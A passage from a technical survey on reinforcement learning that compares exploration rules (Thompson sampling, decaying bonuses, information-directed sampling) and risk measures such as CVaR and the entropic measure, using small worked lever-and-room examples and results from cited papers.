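
The best rule also depends on who sees the responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which applies Thompson sampling to LLM alignment, distinguishes between feedback from users and from hired annotators. Poor responses harm users' experience, but annotators can safely judge them if those responses are informative. The paper also notes that drawing from the exact posterior is infeasible for nearly all reward models of this size.

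According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most methods that explore actively use optimism, adding a bonus to an objective that trains the language model directly on preferences. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) instead uses Thompson sampling to guide the decisions of language model agents.

The experiments by Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. treat each response as a separate decision, so they resemble a bandit problem more than the row of 20 rooms. In a longer conversation, a clarifying question may be valuable only because of the answer it makes possible later. Both teams leave exploration across several turns to future work.

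## Exploration when rewards are noisy

An agent that draws plausible returns instead of plausible average returns keeps exploring even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose it knows that two actions have normally distributed returns with means of 1 and 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the draws are independent, as in the previous section, the worse action has the higher draw 36% of the time. Choosing it lowers the expected return by 0.5, so the agent loses about 0.18 per step on average, and this loss never shrinks.

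A Thompson sampling agent can do just as badly at first, but its draws vary less as it collects data. The table shows how often each agent picks the worse action when its estimated means are correct.

| Times each action has been tried | Agent that draws returns | Agent that draws means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 36% | 13% |
| 100 | 36% | 0.02% |

More noise makes the error worse. If the best action has nine alternatives, each with a mean return of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, an agent that samples returns picks the best action in fewer than 1% of steps.

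To isolate this effect, Charpentier and colleagues trained all agents with the same epsilon-greedy rule and changed only how the agents chose actions afterwards, in versions of the training tasks with disturbed states, actions or dynamics. Agents that sampled from the epistemic distribution received clearly more reward than agents that sampled from the aleatoric one. Because the training data were the same, the difference came from how the agents chose actions after training.

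### Sampling returns in deterministic games

A wide spread of returns is a good reason to try an action in one setting, where the spread comes from the agent's own poor choices later on. Suppose a back room has two levers, one that always pays 10 coins and one that always pays nothing, and the agent still pulls them at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking in returns 9 or 0, for an average of 4.5, so an agent that compares averages would rather take 5 coins in the lobby. But once the agent always pulls the lever that pays, walking in is worth 9.

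In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) built an agent on this argument. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action's return, and uses dropout to represent epistemic uncertainty. At each step, the agent samples a dropout mask, samples a return for every action from the resulting distributions, and takes the action with the highest sampled return. They restrict the method to deterministic environments. They note that in a stochastic environment, the agent should act on the expectation of the added noise, because it cannot influence that noise.

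The network learns its standard deviations from the target

σ(s,a) = γ Σ π(a′|s′) σ(s′,a′)

where π(a′|s′) is the probability that the agent takes action a′ in the next state. This formula leaves out differences between the means of the next actions. For the two levers, whose own standard deviations are both 0, it gives 0, although the payment under random pulls has a standard deviation of 5. With γ below 1, the formula holds everywhere only if every σ is zero. The learned spread therefore begins as whatever the untrained network outputs and fades with experience, much as epistemic uncertainty should. Moerland and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it means that success with this target says little about sampling from true return distributions. They also tried a target built from sampled returns, which does not have this flaw, and report comparable results.

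The main test was a chain of states in which only one sequence of actions earns a reward. The correct action in each state was fixed at random beforehand. Over five repetitions, epsilon-greedy exploration failed even on the shortest chain. Sampling from either distribution alone helped, and sampling from both worked best, although every method struggled on a chain of length 100. On a set of standard control tasks, the sampling methods did about as well as epsilon-greedy or somewhat better.

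### Learning a distribution but acting on its mean

*Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Agrawal, 2018) also combines a return distribution with uncertainty about the network's weights. Its agent samples a set of weights θ, rather than a return, and takes the action with the highest mean return under those weights, which is approximate Thompson sampling. The return distribution matters only during training, where it determines how strongly an observed return counts as evidence about the weights.

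In the practical version, each return distribution is Gaussian with mean Q_θ(s,a) and a fixed standard deviation σ. Training looks for a distribution q over weights that minimises

E_q[ Σᵢ (Q_θ(s,a) − xᵢ)² / 2σ² ] − H(q)

where the xᵢ are sampled targets and H(q) is the entropy of q. The first term favours weights that fit the targets, and the entropy term stops q from collapsing onto a single set of weights. For a bandit with Gaussian rewards of known variance, the minimum is the exact posterior, so the method becomes exact Thompson sampling.

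A fixed σ keeps the agent from favoring actions just because they are noisy, but it also keeps the agent from accounting for the extra samples that noisy actions need. If σ is 1 and a lever's payments have a standard deviation of 5, then after 25 pulls the agent's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the real standard error is 1. The agent may stop choosing a good but noisy lever after a few unlucky pulls. Tang and Agrawal found that σ was critical to performance and chose it by an extensive search.

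Tang and Agrawal tested their agent on chains of 10, 50 and 100 states, averaging over five seeds. All methods solved the shortest chain. DQN made no progress at 50 states, and at 100 states NoisyNet, which adds learned noise to the weights, also made no progress. Tang and Agrawal's agent still improved at 100 states, though less consistently than bootstrapped DQN. Moving right was correct in every state, so these chains have the same weakness that Janz and colleagues found in earlier tests. Tang and Agrawal's agent also learned much faster on three control tasks with rewards only at the end of an episode.

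### A bonus that fades

An agent can use the spread of an action's returns to guide exploration, but only if it divides that spread by something that grows with experience. For example, if the returns have a standard deviation of σ and the agent has tried the action n times, the standard error of the average return is σ/√n.

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, demonstrated the mistake with a ten-armed bandit. The best arm had a standard deviation of 1 and the others had 5. An agent that maximised the estimated mean plus a constant multiple of the standard deviation kept choosing the noisy arms. Mavrin and colleagues replaced the constant with a multiplier that shrinks with the total number of steps t:

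c_t = c √(log t / t)

This fixed the problem in their bandit. For example, a quiet action might have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy one a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. With a constant multiplier of 1, their scores are 2 and 5.5, so the agent keeps choosing the noisy action and loses an average of 0.5 per step forever. With the decaying schedule and c = 1, it switches to the quiet action after about 380 steps, for a total loss of about 190. The delay depends heavily on c, and with c = 50 the switch comes after about 2.3 million steps.

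The spread of the quantiles is most useful for exploration early in training, when it partly reflects epistemic uncertainty. A single undertrained network makes errors that render its variance a poor measure of risk, but these errors can also lead the agent to try unfamiliar actions. However, the spread is not guaranteed to be largest for the least familiar actions.

The schedule's weakness is that it depends on the total number of steps rather than the number of visits. If the agent tries all actions equally often, √t and √n grow together and the bonus behaves like a confidence bound. But an agent that discovers a new room late in training gets almost no bonus for exploring it. With c = 50, the multiplier is about 4.2 at step 1,000 and 0.19 at step one million, whether or not the agent has seen the room before.

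Mavrin and colleagues also restrict the bonus to the upper half of the distribution. With quantiles θ₁ to θ_N, they measure

σ₊² = (1/2N) Σ (θ_{N/2} − θᵢ)², for i = N/2, …, N

The quantile lists 0, 0, 0, 10 and −5, 5, 5, 5 have the same mean, 2.5, and the same variance, 18.75. The upper-tail measure is 12.5 for the first and 0 for the second, so a bonus based on it favors a rare large gain over a rare large loss. In a bandit with skewed rewards, this bonus beat one based on the full variance. This is puzzling because the paper describes the best arm as having a long lower tail and the others long upper tails, which should give the best arm the smallest bonus.

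On Atari, Mavrin and colleagues tested a QR-DQN agent that explored only through this bonus, with c = 50. They ran it three times on each of 49 games, for 40 million frames per run. Its cumulative reward was on average 483% higher than that of epsilon-greedy QR-DQN, but much of the gain came from a few hard games, above all Venture. The median score also improved. On Venture, a constant multiplier did much worse than the decaying one, which supports the bandit result. In the CARLA driving simulator, the agent approached the best safety scores in about half the time QR-DQN needed.

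Later work refined both parts of the rule. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the fading schedule to the agent's risk preference, so the agent favors high-variance actions at first and gradually becomes neutral or cautious. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the decaying bonus but computes it from more accurate quantile estimates, and explores more efficiently than the original on three Atari games. Better quantiles also improve the value estimates, so the gain may not come from the bonus alone.

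### Weighing regret against information

An agent that knows which actions are noisy can prefer actions whose outcomes are easy to learn from. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares total predictive uncertainty with expected information gain in a regression example. When the noise was equal everywhere, both were high in the same places. When one region was noisier, total uncertainty peaked there despite ample data, while expected information gain stayed low.

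Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, sets information against its cost. In its simplest form, the agent takes the action with the lowest ratio

Δ(a)² / I(a)

where Δ(a) is the expected regret of the action and I(a) is the information it is expected to provide. The square makes it possible to bound the total regret. If the chosen ratio never exceeds Ψ, the regret at each step is at most √(Ψ I). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total over T steps is then at most √(Ψ T × total information). As long as the total information grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero.

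This rule solves the 1,000-lever puzzle from the previous section, where exactly one lever pays and a sign identifies it. Suppose that lever pays 1 coin, and measure information by how much the agent learns about which lever is best. Reading the sign forgoes 1 coin but gives log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 units of information, for a ratio of about 0.14. Pulling an arbitrary lever forgoes almost as much on average and gives only about 0.008 units, for a ratio of about 126. The agent therefore reads the sign.

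In 2018, Johannes Kirschner and Andreas Krause adapted the method to bandits in which some actions are noisier than others. One of their information measures is

I(a) = log(1 + σ(a)² / ρ(a)²)

where σ² is the epistemic variance of the action's mean and ρ² is the variance of its outcomes. Apart from a factor of ½, this has the same form as the formula that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used to rank memories. The true regret is unknown, so the agent uses a pessimistic estimate, the highest plausible value of any action minus the lowest plausible value of this one:

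Δ(a) = max [ μ(a′) + λσ(a′) ] − [ μ(a) − λσ(a) ]

Here μ is the estimated mean, λ sets the width of the plausible range, and the maximum is over all actions a′. Suppose two actions are equally unknown, and λ is 1.

| | Quiet action | Noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean μ | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Epistemic variance σ² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance ρ² | 0.25 | 4 |
| Regret estimate Δ | 1.1 | 1.0 |
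| Information I | 0.69 | 0.061 |
| Ratio Δ²/I | 1.7 | 16.5 |

The agent picks the action with less noisy rewards, even though its estimated mean reward is slightly lower. One try halves that action's epistemic variance, while the noisier action would need 16 tries for the same reduction. An optimistic agent that adds one epistemic standard deviation to each mean would choose the noisier action. A Thompson sampling agent would choose it 56% of the time.

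*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) extends the regret bounds to discounted rewards and adds a parameter that controls the balance between greedy and exploratory behaviour. *Empirical Bound Information-Directed Sampling for Norm-Agnostic Bandits* (2025) studies bandits whose rewards depend linearly on unknown weights. The plausible ranges depend on an assumed limit on the size of those weights, and a loose limit causes too much exploration early on. The paper's algorithm learns a tighter limit from data, using a separate information measure in its first phase.

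### Information-directed sampling with deep networks

Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018) applied the rule to Atari games in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the mean μ and epistemic variance σ² of each action value from the ten heads of a bootstrapped DQN. They estimated ρ² from the variance of the return distribution, which a further head learns with C51, a method that assigns probabilities to 51 fixed return values.

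Return variances differ greatly between games, so Nikolov and colleagues divide each action's variance by the average over all actions in that state. They also set a minimum of 0.25 for the result, so that the agent does not fixate on actions that seem to have no noise. With these changes and λ = 0.1, as they use, the ratios in the example become 0.058 for the quiet action and 0.080 for the noisy one, so the agent only narrowly favors the quiet action. The division also removes differences in overall noise between states, so if all actions in a state are equally noisy, each gets a ρ² of about 1, however little the agent could learn there.

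An agent using this deep version would not read the sign in the lever puzzle. The formula measures how much an outcome reveals about the value of the action taken, and reading the sign is already known to give no reward.

Nikolov and colleagues trained on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three seeds for their own agents. The scores are percentages of a human baseline and come from each agent's best evaluation during training.

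| Agent | How it explores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | Thompson sampling | 553% | 139% |
| C51 | Epsilon-greedy | 721% | 178% |
| DQN-IDS | Regret–information ratio, constant ρ² | 757% | 187% |
| QR-DQN | Epsilon-greedy | 888% | 193% |
| C51-IDS | Regret–information ratio, learned ρ² | 1058% | 253% |

The most informative comparison is between DQN-IDS, which scored 187%, and C51-IDS, which scored 253%. Learning a return distribution usually improves a network's internal features, but here the researchers prevented the C51 head from changing the layers it shared with the other heads. The gain therefore came mainly from using the noise estimate to choose actions. The gap between bootstrapped DQN and DQN-IDS is weaker evidence that the ratio itself helps, because the two also used different optimisers.

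Much of the noise estimated in the Atari experiment may have come from the agent's changing policy. Atari games are nearly deterministic apart from the random idle moves at the start of each episode, but Nikolov and colleagues point out that returns and bootstrapped targets also vary because the agent's policy keeps changing. The result therefore does not show how well the method handles an environment that is itself random.

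In a related objection, Clements and colleagues note that Nikolov and colleagues take ρ² from a single learned distribution, whose variance also includes uncertainty from lack of training. This inflates ρ² for unfamiliar actions, so the information formula discourages exploration where it is most needed. Suppose an untried action always gives the same return, the heads disagree about its value with a variance of 4, and the return head also has a variance of 4 purely from lack of training. Ignoring the division by the average, the information is log 2, or 0.69. With the correct noise variance of zero, raised to the floor of 0.25, it would be log 17, or 2.83. Mavrin and colleagues' agent instead adds the spread as a bonus, so the same error makes it explore unfamiliar actions more.

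Clements and colleagues did not test how much this error hurts Nikolov and colleagues' agent. Their covariance estimate could replace the agent's noise term, and they mention information-directed exploration as a possible use. A better noise estimate would not correct the epistemic term if the ensemble is wrongly confident, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues list the agent among the ensemble methods whose exploration they consider brittle.

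Recent systems have moved away from the ratio. Asghari and colleagues' method for choosing pairs of responses does not weigh regret against information, although they call it "information-directed exploration". *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) derives its exploration term from the training objective of a distributional agent, so the agent needs no separately designed bonus.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the best of M tries. Suppose the agent believes that exactly one of two actions pays 1 coin, with a 75% chance that it is the first. With one try, the best policy always takes the first action. With two, it takes the first action with 75% probability on each try, because repeating a wrong choice gains nothing. The best try is the one whose action has the highest average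 reward, not the highest single outcome, so in principle the agent does not favor an action just because its reward is random with known odds.

Their deep agent approximates this without an explicit posterior. It treats changes in its value estimates during training as epistemic uncertainty, although noisy rewards can also cause such changes. On MinAtar, the agent outperformed PPO (a standard policy-learning method) with a conventional exploration bonus, and it was competitive with a tuned version on the larger game Craftax.

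## Risk-averse choice with a learned return distribution

An exploring agent should ignore the noise in an action's outcomes, but an agent that must avoid bad outcomes has to take that noise into account. It can score each action with a risk measure, which reduces the action's return distribution to a single number that depends on more than the mean, and then take the action with the highest score. Networks such as QR-DQN already output the quantiles needed for this calculation. The harder problems are choosing a sensible measure and applying it to decisions over several steps.

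### Four ways to score a gamble

Suppose a rare-loss lever pays 6 coins 90% of the time and costs the agent 4 coins otherwise. A rare-gain lever pays 4 coins 90% of the time and 14 otherwise. Both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Four common rules score them as follows:

- Mean minus standard deviation: E[Z] − λ SD(Z), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Mean minus variance: E[Z] − λ Var(Z).
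- CVaR: the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. With N quantiles, the agent averages roughly the lowest αN of them.
- The entropic measure: −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)]. The exponential gives bad returns a very large weight, and a larger β makes the agent more cautious. For small β, the score is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

| Rule | Rare-loss lever | Rare-gain lever |
|---|---|---|
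| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Entropic, β = 0.2 | 3.53 | 4.45 |

The rules based on spread penalise unusual gains and losses alike, so they give the levers the same score. CVaR gives the largest difference between them. The worst 20% of the rare-loss lever's payments are half −4 and half 6, with a mean of 1, while the worst 20% of the rare-gain lever's payments are all 4.

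A change of units also affects the rules differently. If the agent counts in tenths of a coin, every payment becomes ten times larger, and so do the standard-deviation and CVaR scores, so their rankings stay the same. The variance and entropic rules keep their rankings only if the designer divides λ and β by ten.

### Refusing a free prize

If every payment from the rare-gain lever is reduced by 4 coins, the lever pays 10 coins with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its score under the standard-deviation rule with λ = 0.5 is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent rejects the lever even though pulling it can never leave the agent worse off.

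A bigger prize does not change the agent's choice, because it raises the mean and the standard deviation in proportion. With λ = 0.5, the agent refuses every free prize that it has less than a 20% chance of winning, whether the prize is 10 coins or a million. UA-DQN also penalises the standard deviation, so its rule has the same flaw.

With the variance rule, a bigger prize can make the offer less attractive. With λ = 0.1, the agent accepts a 10% chance of 10 coins, which scores 0.1, but refuses a 10% chance of 12 coins, which scores −0.096.

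Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, show that adding the variance to the mean cost can violate monotonicity, the requirement that an option that does at least as well as another whatever happens should score at least as well. In their example, two robot controllers face four equally likely disturbances. The first controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second, even though its cost is never lower than the first's.

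The mean, the worst case, CVaR and the entropic measure are all monotone. A version of the standard-deviation rule that counts only shortfalls below the mean is also monotone if λ is at most 1. The free prize scores 0.45 under the entropic measure with β = 0.2 and 0.53 under the shortfall rule with λ = 0.5. Under CVaR with α = 0.2 it scores 0, because the worst 20% of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

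Value at risk (VaR), a single quantile, is also monotone, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond that quantile are. Majumdar and Pavone describe a case where VaR favours an option with a 20% chance of costing ten billion over one that never costs more than 3, because the chosen quantile is 1.99 for the first and 2 for the second. They note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, replaced VaR with CVaR for assessing market risk.

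Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for risk measures in robotics, including monotonicity. CVaR satisfies all six, and every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, where CVaR at α = 1 is the ordinary mean. Including the mean in this average is a simple way to account for the good outcomes that CVaR ignores at lower α. Giving half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR at α = 0.2 scores the free prize at 0.5, so the agent accepts it.

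### Why the best choice at each step can be wrong for the episode

Suppose an agent pulls a lever in a first room. Half the time it wins 10 coins and the game ends. Otherwise it gets nothing and moves to a second room, where it can take 1 coin or pull another lever that pays 10 coins or nothing with equal probability. The objective is to maximize the CVaR of the undiscounted return at α = 0.4.

| Plan for the second room | CVaR from the start | CVaR from the second room |
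|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Pull the lever | 3.75 | 0 |

At the start, an agent that plans to pull both levers has only a 25% chance of ending up with nothing, so the worst 40% of games includes some that pay 10 coins, and the CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 10)/0.4 = 3.75. In the second room, the agent has a 50% chance of getting nothing, so the worst 40% of outcomes are all zero. An agent that recalculates there will drop its plan and take the coin, even though it has learned nothing that the plan did not already allow for. This change of plan is called dynamic inconsistency. The example follows a proof in Lim and Malik's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022).

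The 3.75 is a static risk: the agent applies the measure once, to the total return of the whole episode. A nested risk applies the measure again at every step:

D(s,a) = CVaR_α[ r + γ max D(s′,a′) ]

This resembles the usual equation for action values and always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In the example, an agent following the nested rule takes the coin and never has reason to change its plan.

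However, the nested score is not the CVaR of the total return the agent will receive, and it can be too low or too high. For pulling both levers, the nested score is 0, while the true CVaR is 3.75. The score is too high if the agent wins 10 coins only when two steps both succeed, each with a probability of 90%. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total is 6.2, but the nested calculation gives 8 after the first success and therefore 6.4 at the start.

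Majumdar and Pavone prefer nested measures because, they argue, a plan that looks less risky than another in every situation the agent could reach next should also look less risky now. Static CVaR violates this in the two-room example, where taking the coin is never the worse plan after the first pull but is the worse plan before it. Majumdar and Pavone concede that a nested score is harder to interpret. Lim and Malik see nothing irrational in behaviour that depends on past rewards, since an agent that has already collected a lot can take more risk. Static risk seems the better fit when harm depends on the final total, as with a bill due at the end of the game. A nested measure makes more sense if the agent must be able to justify each decision based on its situation at the time.

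The entropic measure avoids the conflict when there is no discounting. With β = 0.2, the second lever scores 2.83 and the coin scores 1. From the start, the plan to pull the lever scores 5.23 and the plan to take the coin scores 3.70, so the agent prefers the lever at both points. Applying the measure step by step also gives 5.23, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, which the agent can average one step at a time. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) cites a proof that no other measure based on a utility function is dynamically consistent. With discounting, the calculation must use a smaller β at each later step.

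### Carrying a threshold

To optimise static CVaR, the agent needs to remember how it has done so far. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough. Their method starts from another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − Z, 0)]/α }

Here b is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimize this average shortfall. After each reward r, it updates the threshold to (b − r)/γ, the return it still needs from the rest of the game.

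In the two-room game, if the agent starts with b = 10 and the first lever fails, it still needs 10 coins. Taking the coin would leave it 9 short, while pulling the lever would leave it 5 short on average, so it pulls the lever. The average shortfall from the start is 2.5, and the formula gives 10 − 2.5/0.4 = 3.75. With b = 1, the agent would take the coin in the second room and score 1. Because 3.75 is higher, the agent starts with b = 10 and sticks to its plan.

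The 2011 method is hard to use for learning. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that the agent gets no learning signal until the end of the game, when it finds out the shortfall. Before then, the update only passes values back from later states. The only bounded value function that satisfies this update is zero everywhere, which gives the agent no way to tell which action is better.

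Muni and colleagues give the agent a reward at every step instead:

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

This is the amount by which the latest reward reduces the shortfall. An agent that wins 10 coins receives 10 if it needs 10, but only 1 if it needs 1. Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the total reduction in the shortfall, so the best policy for each threshold does not change. The correct values are the only bounded solution of the new update, and repeated updates converge to them. Muni and colleagues store the threshold on a grid, which introduces an error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer. A single run finds policies for every risk level, because each level corresponds to a different starting threshold.

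Lim and Malik's version fits more easily into a deep network because it learns one return distribution per action instead of one for every threshold. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets the threshold to the α-quantile of that action's return. It then updates the threshold after each reward and takes the action with the smallest average shortfall below it. The same rule selects actions for the training targets. But the correct distribution is known to be a stable solution only under conditions that include the best policy's action in a state not depending on the reward already received. Whether training converges to that distribution is still an open question.

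Lim and Malik tested the method on a three-step task. At each step, the agent chose between a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. For the last step alone, the safer reward has the higher CVaR when α is below about 0.8. Over the whole task, α must be below about 0.6, because good and bad draws partly cancel. An agent that compared CVaRs anew at each step was therefore too cautious, and the threshold agent achieved a better CVaR at every α tested. The threshold agent also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, using price data from ten large companies, with the clearest gains at low α.

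Another popular fix uses the risk level α as the extra state variable. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that several published claims for this method were wrong. The method correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but it can fail to find the best policy, however finely the agent divides the risk levels.

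A small example shows why. A coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Room B always pays 10 coins. In room A, the agent can take 5 coins or pull a lever that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, both choices have a CVaR of 5, measured before the toss, but the risk-level method gives 6.67.

The method treats CVaR as a contest with an opponent who gives more weight to bad outcomes, within limits set by α. If the agent takes the 5 coins, the opponent puts all the weight on room A. If the agent pulls the lever, the opponent puts half the weight on room A and counts only the pulls that pay nothing. Either way, the average is 5. The faulty calculation lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the opponent divides the weight between the rooms, but a real agent has to commit to a policy first. The opponent's best division in that calculation puts two thirds of the weight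 on room A, which gives 6.67 for either action. Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition works for VaR, and that their objection does not affect methods that track accumulated reward.

### When the targets describe a different policy

A distributional agent can also go wrong by learning about one policy and following another. QR-DQN's targets are computed using the next action with the highest mean return. If a designer keeps these targets and applies a risk measure only when the agent acts, the learned distribution describes the returns from risk-neutral choices after the current action, even though the agent will continue to make risk-averse ones.

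Using the next action with the highest mean in the learning targets can make an action look too risky. Suppose an agent can take 2 coins in the lobby or walk to a back room, with a discount factor of 0.9. The back room offers a certain 3 coins, or a lever that pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. The targets use the lever because it has the higher mean, so they give walking a return of 9 or 0. With α = 0.25, the CVaR of walking is 0, and the agent takes the 2 coins. But if it had walked to the back room, the agent would have used CVaR there too and taken the certain 3 coins, so walking is worth 2.7, more than the 2 coins in the lobby.

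It can also make an action look too safe. In the earlier two-room game, targets based on the mean are computed as if the agent will pull the second lever, which gives the first pull a CVaR of 3.75. The agent therefore plays even when offered 3 coins to stay out. But in the second room it takes the single coin, and the true CVaR of its behaviour is 1.

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) avoided this mismatch by using the risk-averse rule both to act and to choose the next action in the target. Their implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level τ as an input, whereas QR-DQN uses a fixed list of levels. Averaging IQN's output over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean, and drawing them uniformly between 0 and α instead gives CVaR. The designer can therefore change how risk-averse the agent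 is without changing the network.

Matching the targets does not remove dynamic inconsistency. In the two-room game, an IQN agent with α = 0.4 correctly predicts that it will take the coin and gives the first pull a CVaR of 1. It therefore accepts the 3 coins to stay out and misses the plan worth 3.75. Lim and Malik prove that this rule may also fail to find the best policy for nested risk. If the second room held only the lever, a nested agent would value the first pull at 0, while the IQN agent would value it at 3.75.

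In 2018, IQN, choosing actions by their mean return (the risk-neutral rule), reached a median of 218% of a human baseline over 57 Atari games, compared with 193% for QR-DQN. Dabney and colleagues tested several attitudes to risk on six of the games. Two risk-averse rules clearly beat the risk-neutral rule in Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious one, CVaR at α = 0.1, lost some performance in Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking rule did significantly worse than the risk-neutral rule in three of the six games.

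These comparisons used average scores, so they do not show whether risk aversion raised the lowest scores. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may simply have kept the agent alive longer, which raises the score in many games. Lim and Malik later measured the discounted return in Asterix with α = 0.25, over three seeds and 30 million training steps. The agent using the IQN rule had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, while the threshold agent had the highest CVaR. The two studies differ in risk level, performance measure and implementation, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

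Actor-critic agents such as SAC use one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to value them (the critic). The critic's targets normally take the next action from the current policy, so the critic estimates the returns of the policy the agent follows, even if only the actor is risk-averse. The mismatch is therefore mainly a problem for methods such as QR-DQN, whose targets choose the next action by a separate rule.

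### Penalties inside the target

Some agents subtract the risk penalty from the training target. The critic then estimates a score that includes penalties for later steps, rather than the average return. This score resembles a nested risk measure.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean return minus β times its variance as the objective. Earlier methods of this kind train a second critic to predict the variance. The paper replaces that critic with one of two simpler estimates. The first is the spread among ten extra sets of value estimates, each trained on a random half of the agent's steps. The second is the distance between a single set of value estimates and its running average.

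Both track fluctuations in the estimated values, not the variance of the return. Noisy rewards make the estimates fluctuate more, but so does a lack of data. Because the ten sets share their targets, they should end up agreeing if the agent learns in ever smaller steps, as the paper's convergence theorem requires. The penalty should then fade even where the rewards stay random. The theorem's only condition on the penalty is that it has an upper limit, and it guarantees that learning converges, but not that the agent ends up avoiding risk.

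The penalty changed agents' behaviour in experiments. In the puddle world test environment, an agent crosses a space to reach a goal worth 50. Rewards in the central region are random but have the same mean as elsewhere, so an agent that maximises its average return has no reason to avoid it. In the continuous version, with ten seeds, the penalised agents learned to go around the region and had 40–50% less return variance than an ordinary actor-critic, with similar average returns. A table-based version of Q-learning cut the variance by about 83%. The two new estimates performed about as well as a second critic. However, the noise in the central region was symmetric, so the task could not show that the rule also penalises unexpectedly high returns.

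Panda and colleagues also tested the running-average estimate in a simulator built from 58,240 sensor measurements of superconducting-wire production. They ran 400 test episodes for each setting:

| β | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

They highlight β = 0.01, which reduced the standard deviation by 63%, and describe β = 1 as too strong because the spread rises again. But β = 1 has both a higher mean and better results in the worst 10% of episodes. Someone who cares about bad production runs would therefore prefer β = 1, and would choose β = 0.01 only if they considered spread harmful in itself.

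Özalp uses a penalty in the target for a different purpose, to correct overestimated values. Many agents correct them by training two critics and using the lower estimate, which in effect penalises epistemic uncertainty. Özalp objects that this discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar actions. His Stochastic Actor-Critic has a single critic and subtracts β times the standard deviation of the one-step target, both in the target and when training the actor.

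In tests on nine control tasks with five seeds each, Stochastic Actor-Critic scored higher than both SAC and a distributional version of SAC on four tasks. It beat a variant that used the lower of two critics in place of the penalty on eight. The best penalty strength, β, varied widely between tasks, and Özalp chose it separately for each one. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 1,132 to 3,364. In LunarLander, where wind pushes a spacecraft, the same change reduced the score from 266 to −78.

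A likely reason is that the penalty applies to shifting targets and real randomness alike. In a noisy environment, it therefore makes the agent risk-averse, whether or not the designer wants that. In a small navigation task with a danger zone, agents with a larger β took a longer route, although Özalp ran only one seed for each setting.

### How much data the entropic measure needs

The entropic measure is monotone and dynamically consistent, but estimating it can require a lot of data. Suppose a policy almost always returns 10 but fails with a return of 0 about once in 22,000 episodes. The failures lower the mean by less than 0.001, but with β = 1 they lower the entropic score by about 0.69, from 10 to 9.31. An agent that has run 5,000 episodes has probably never seen a failure, in which case it cannot distinguish this policy from one that always returns 10.

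Essakine and Vernade prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose entropic score is within ε of the best. For small ε, there are environments where every algorithm needs a number that grows at least as fast as

(SAH/ε²) e^{βG}

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and G the largest total reward possible in one episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so G is at most H.

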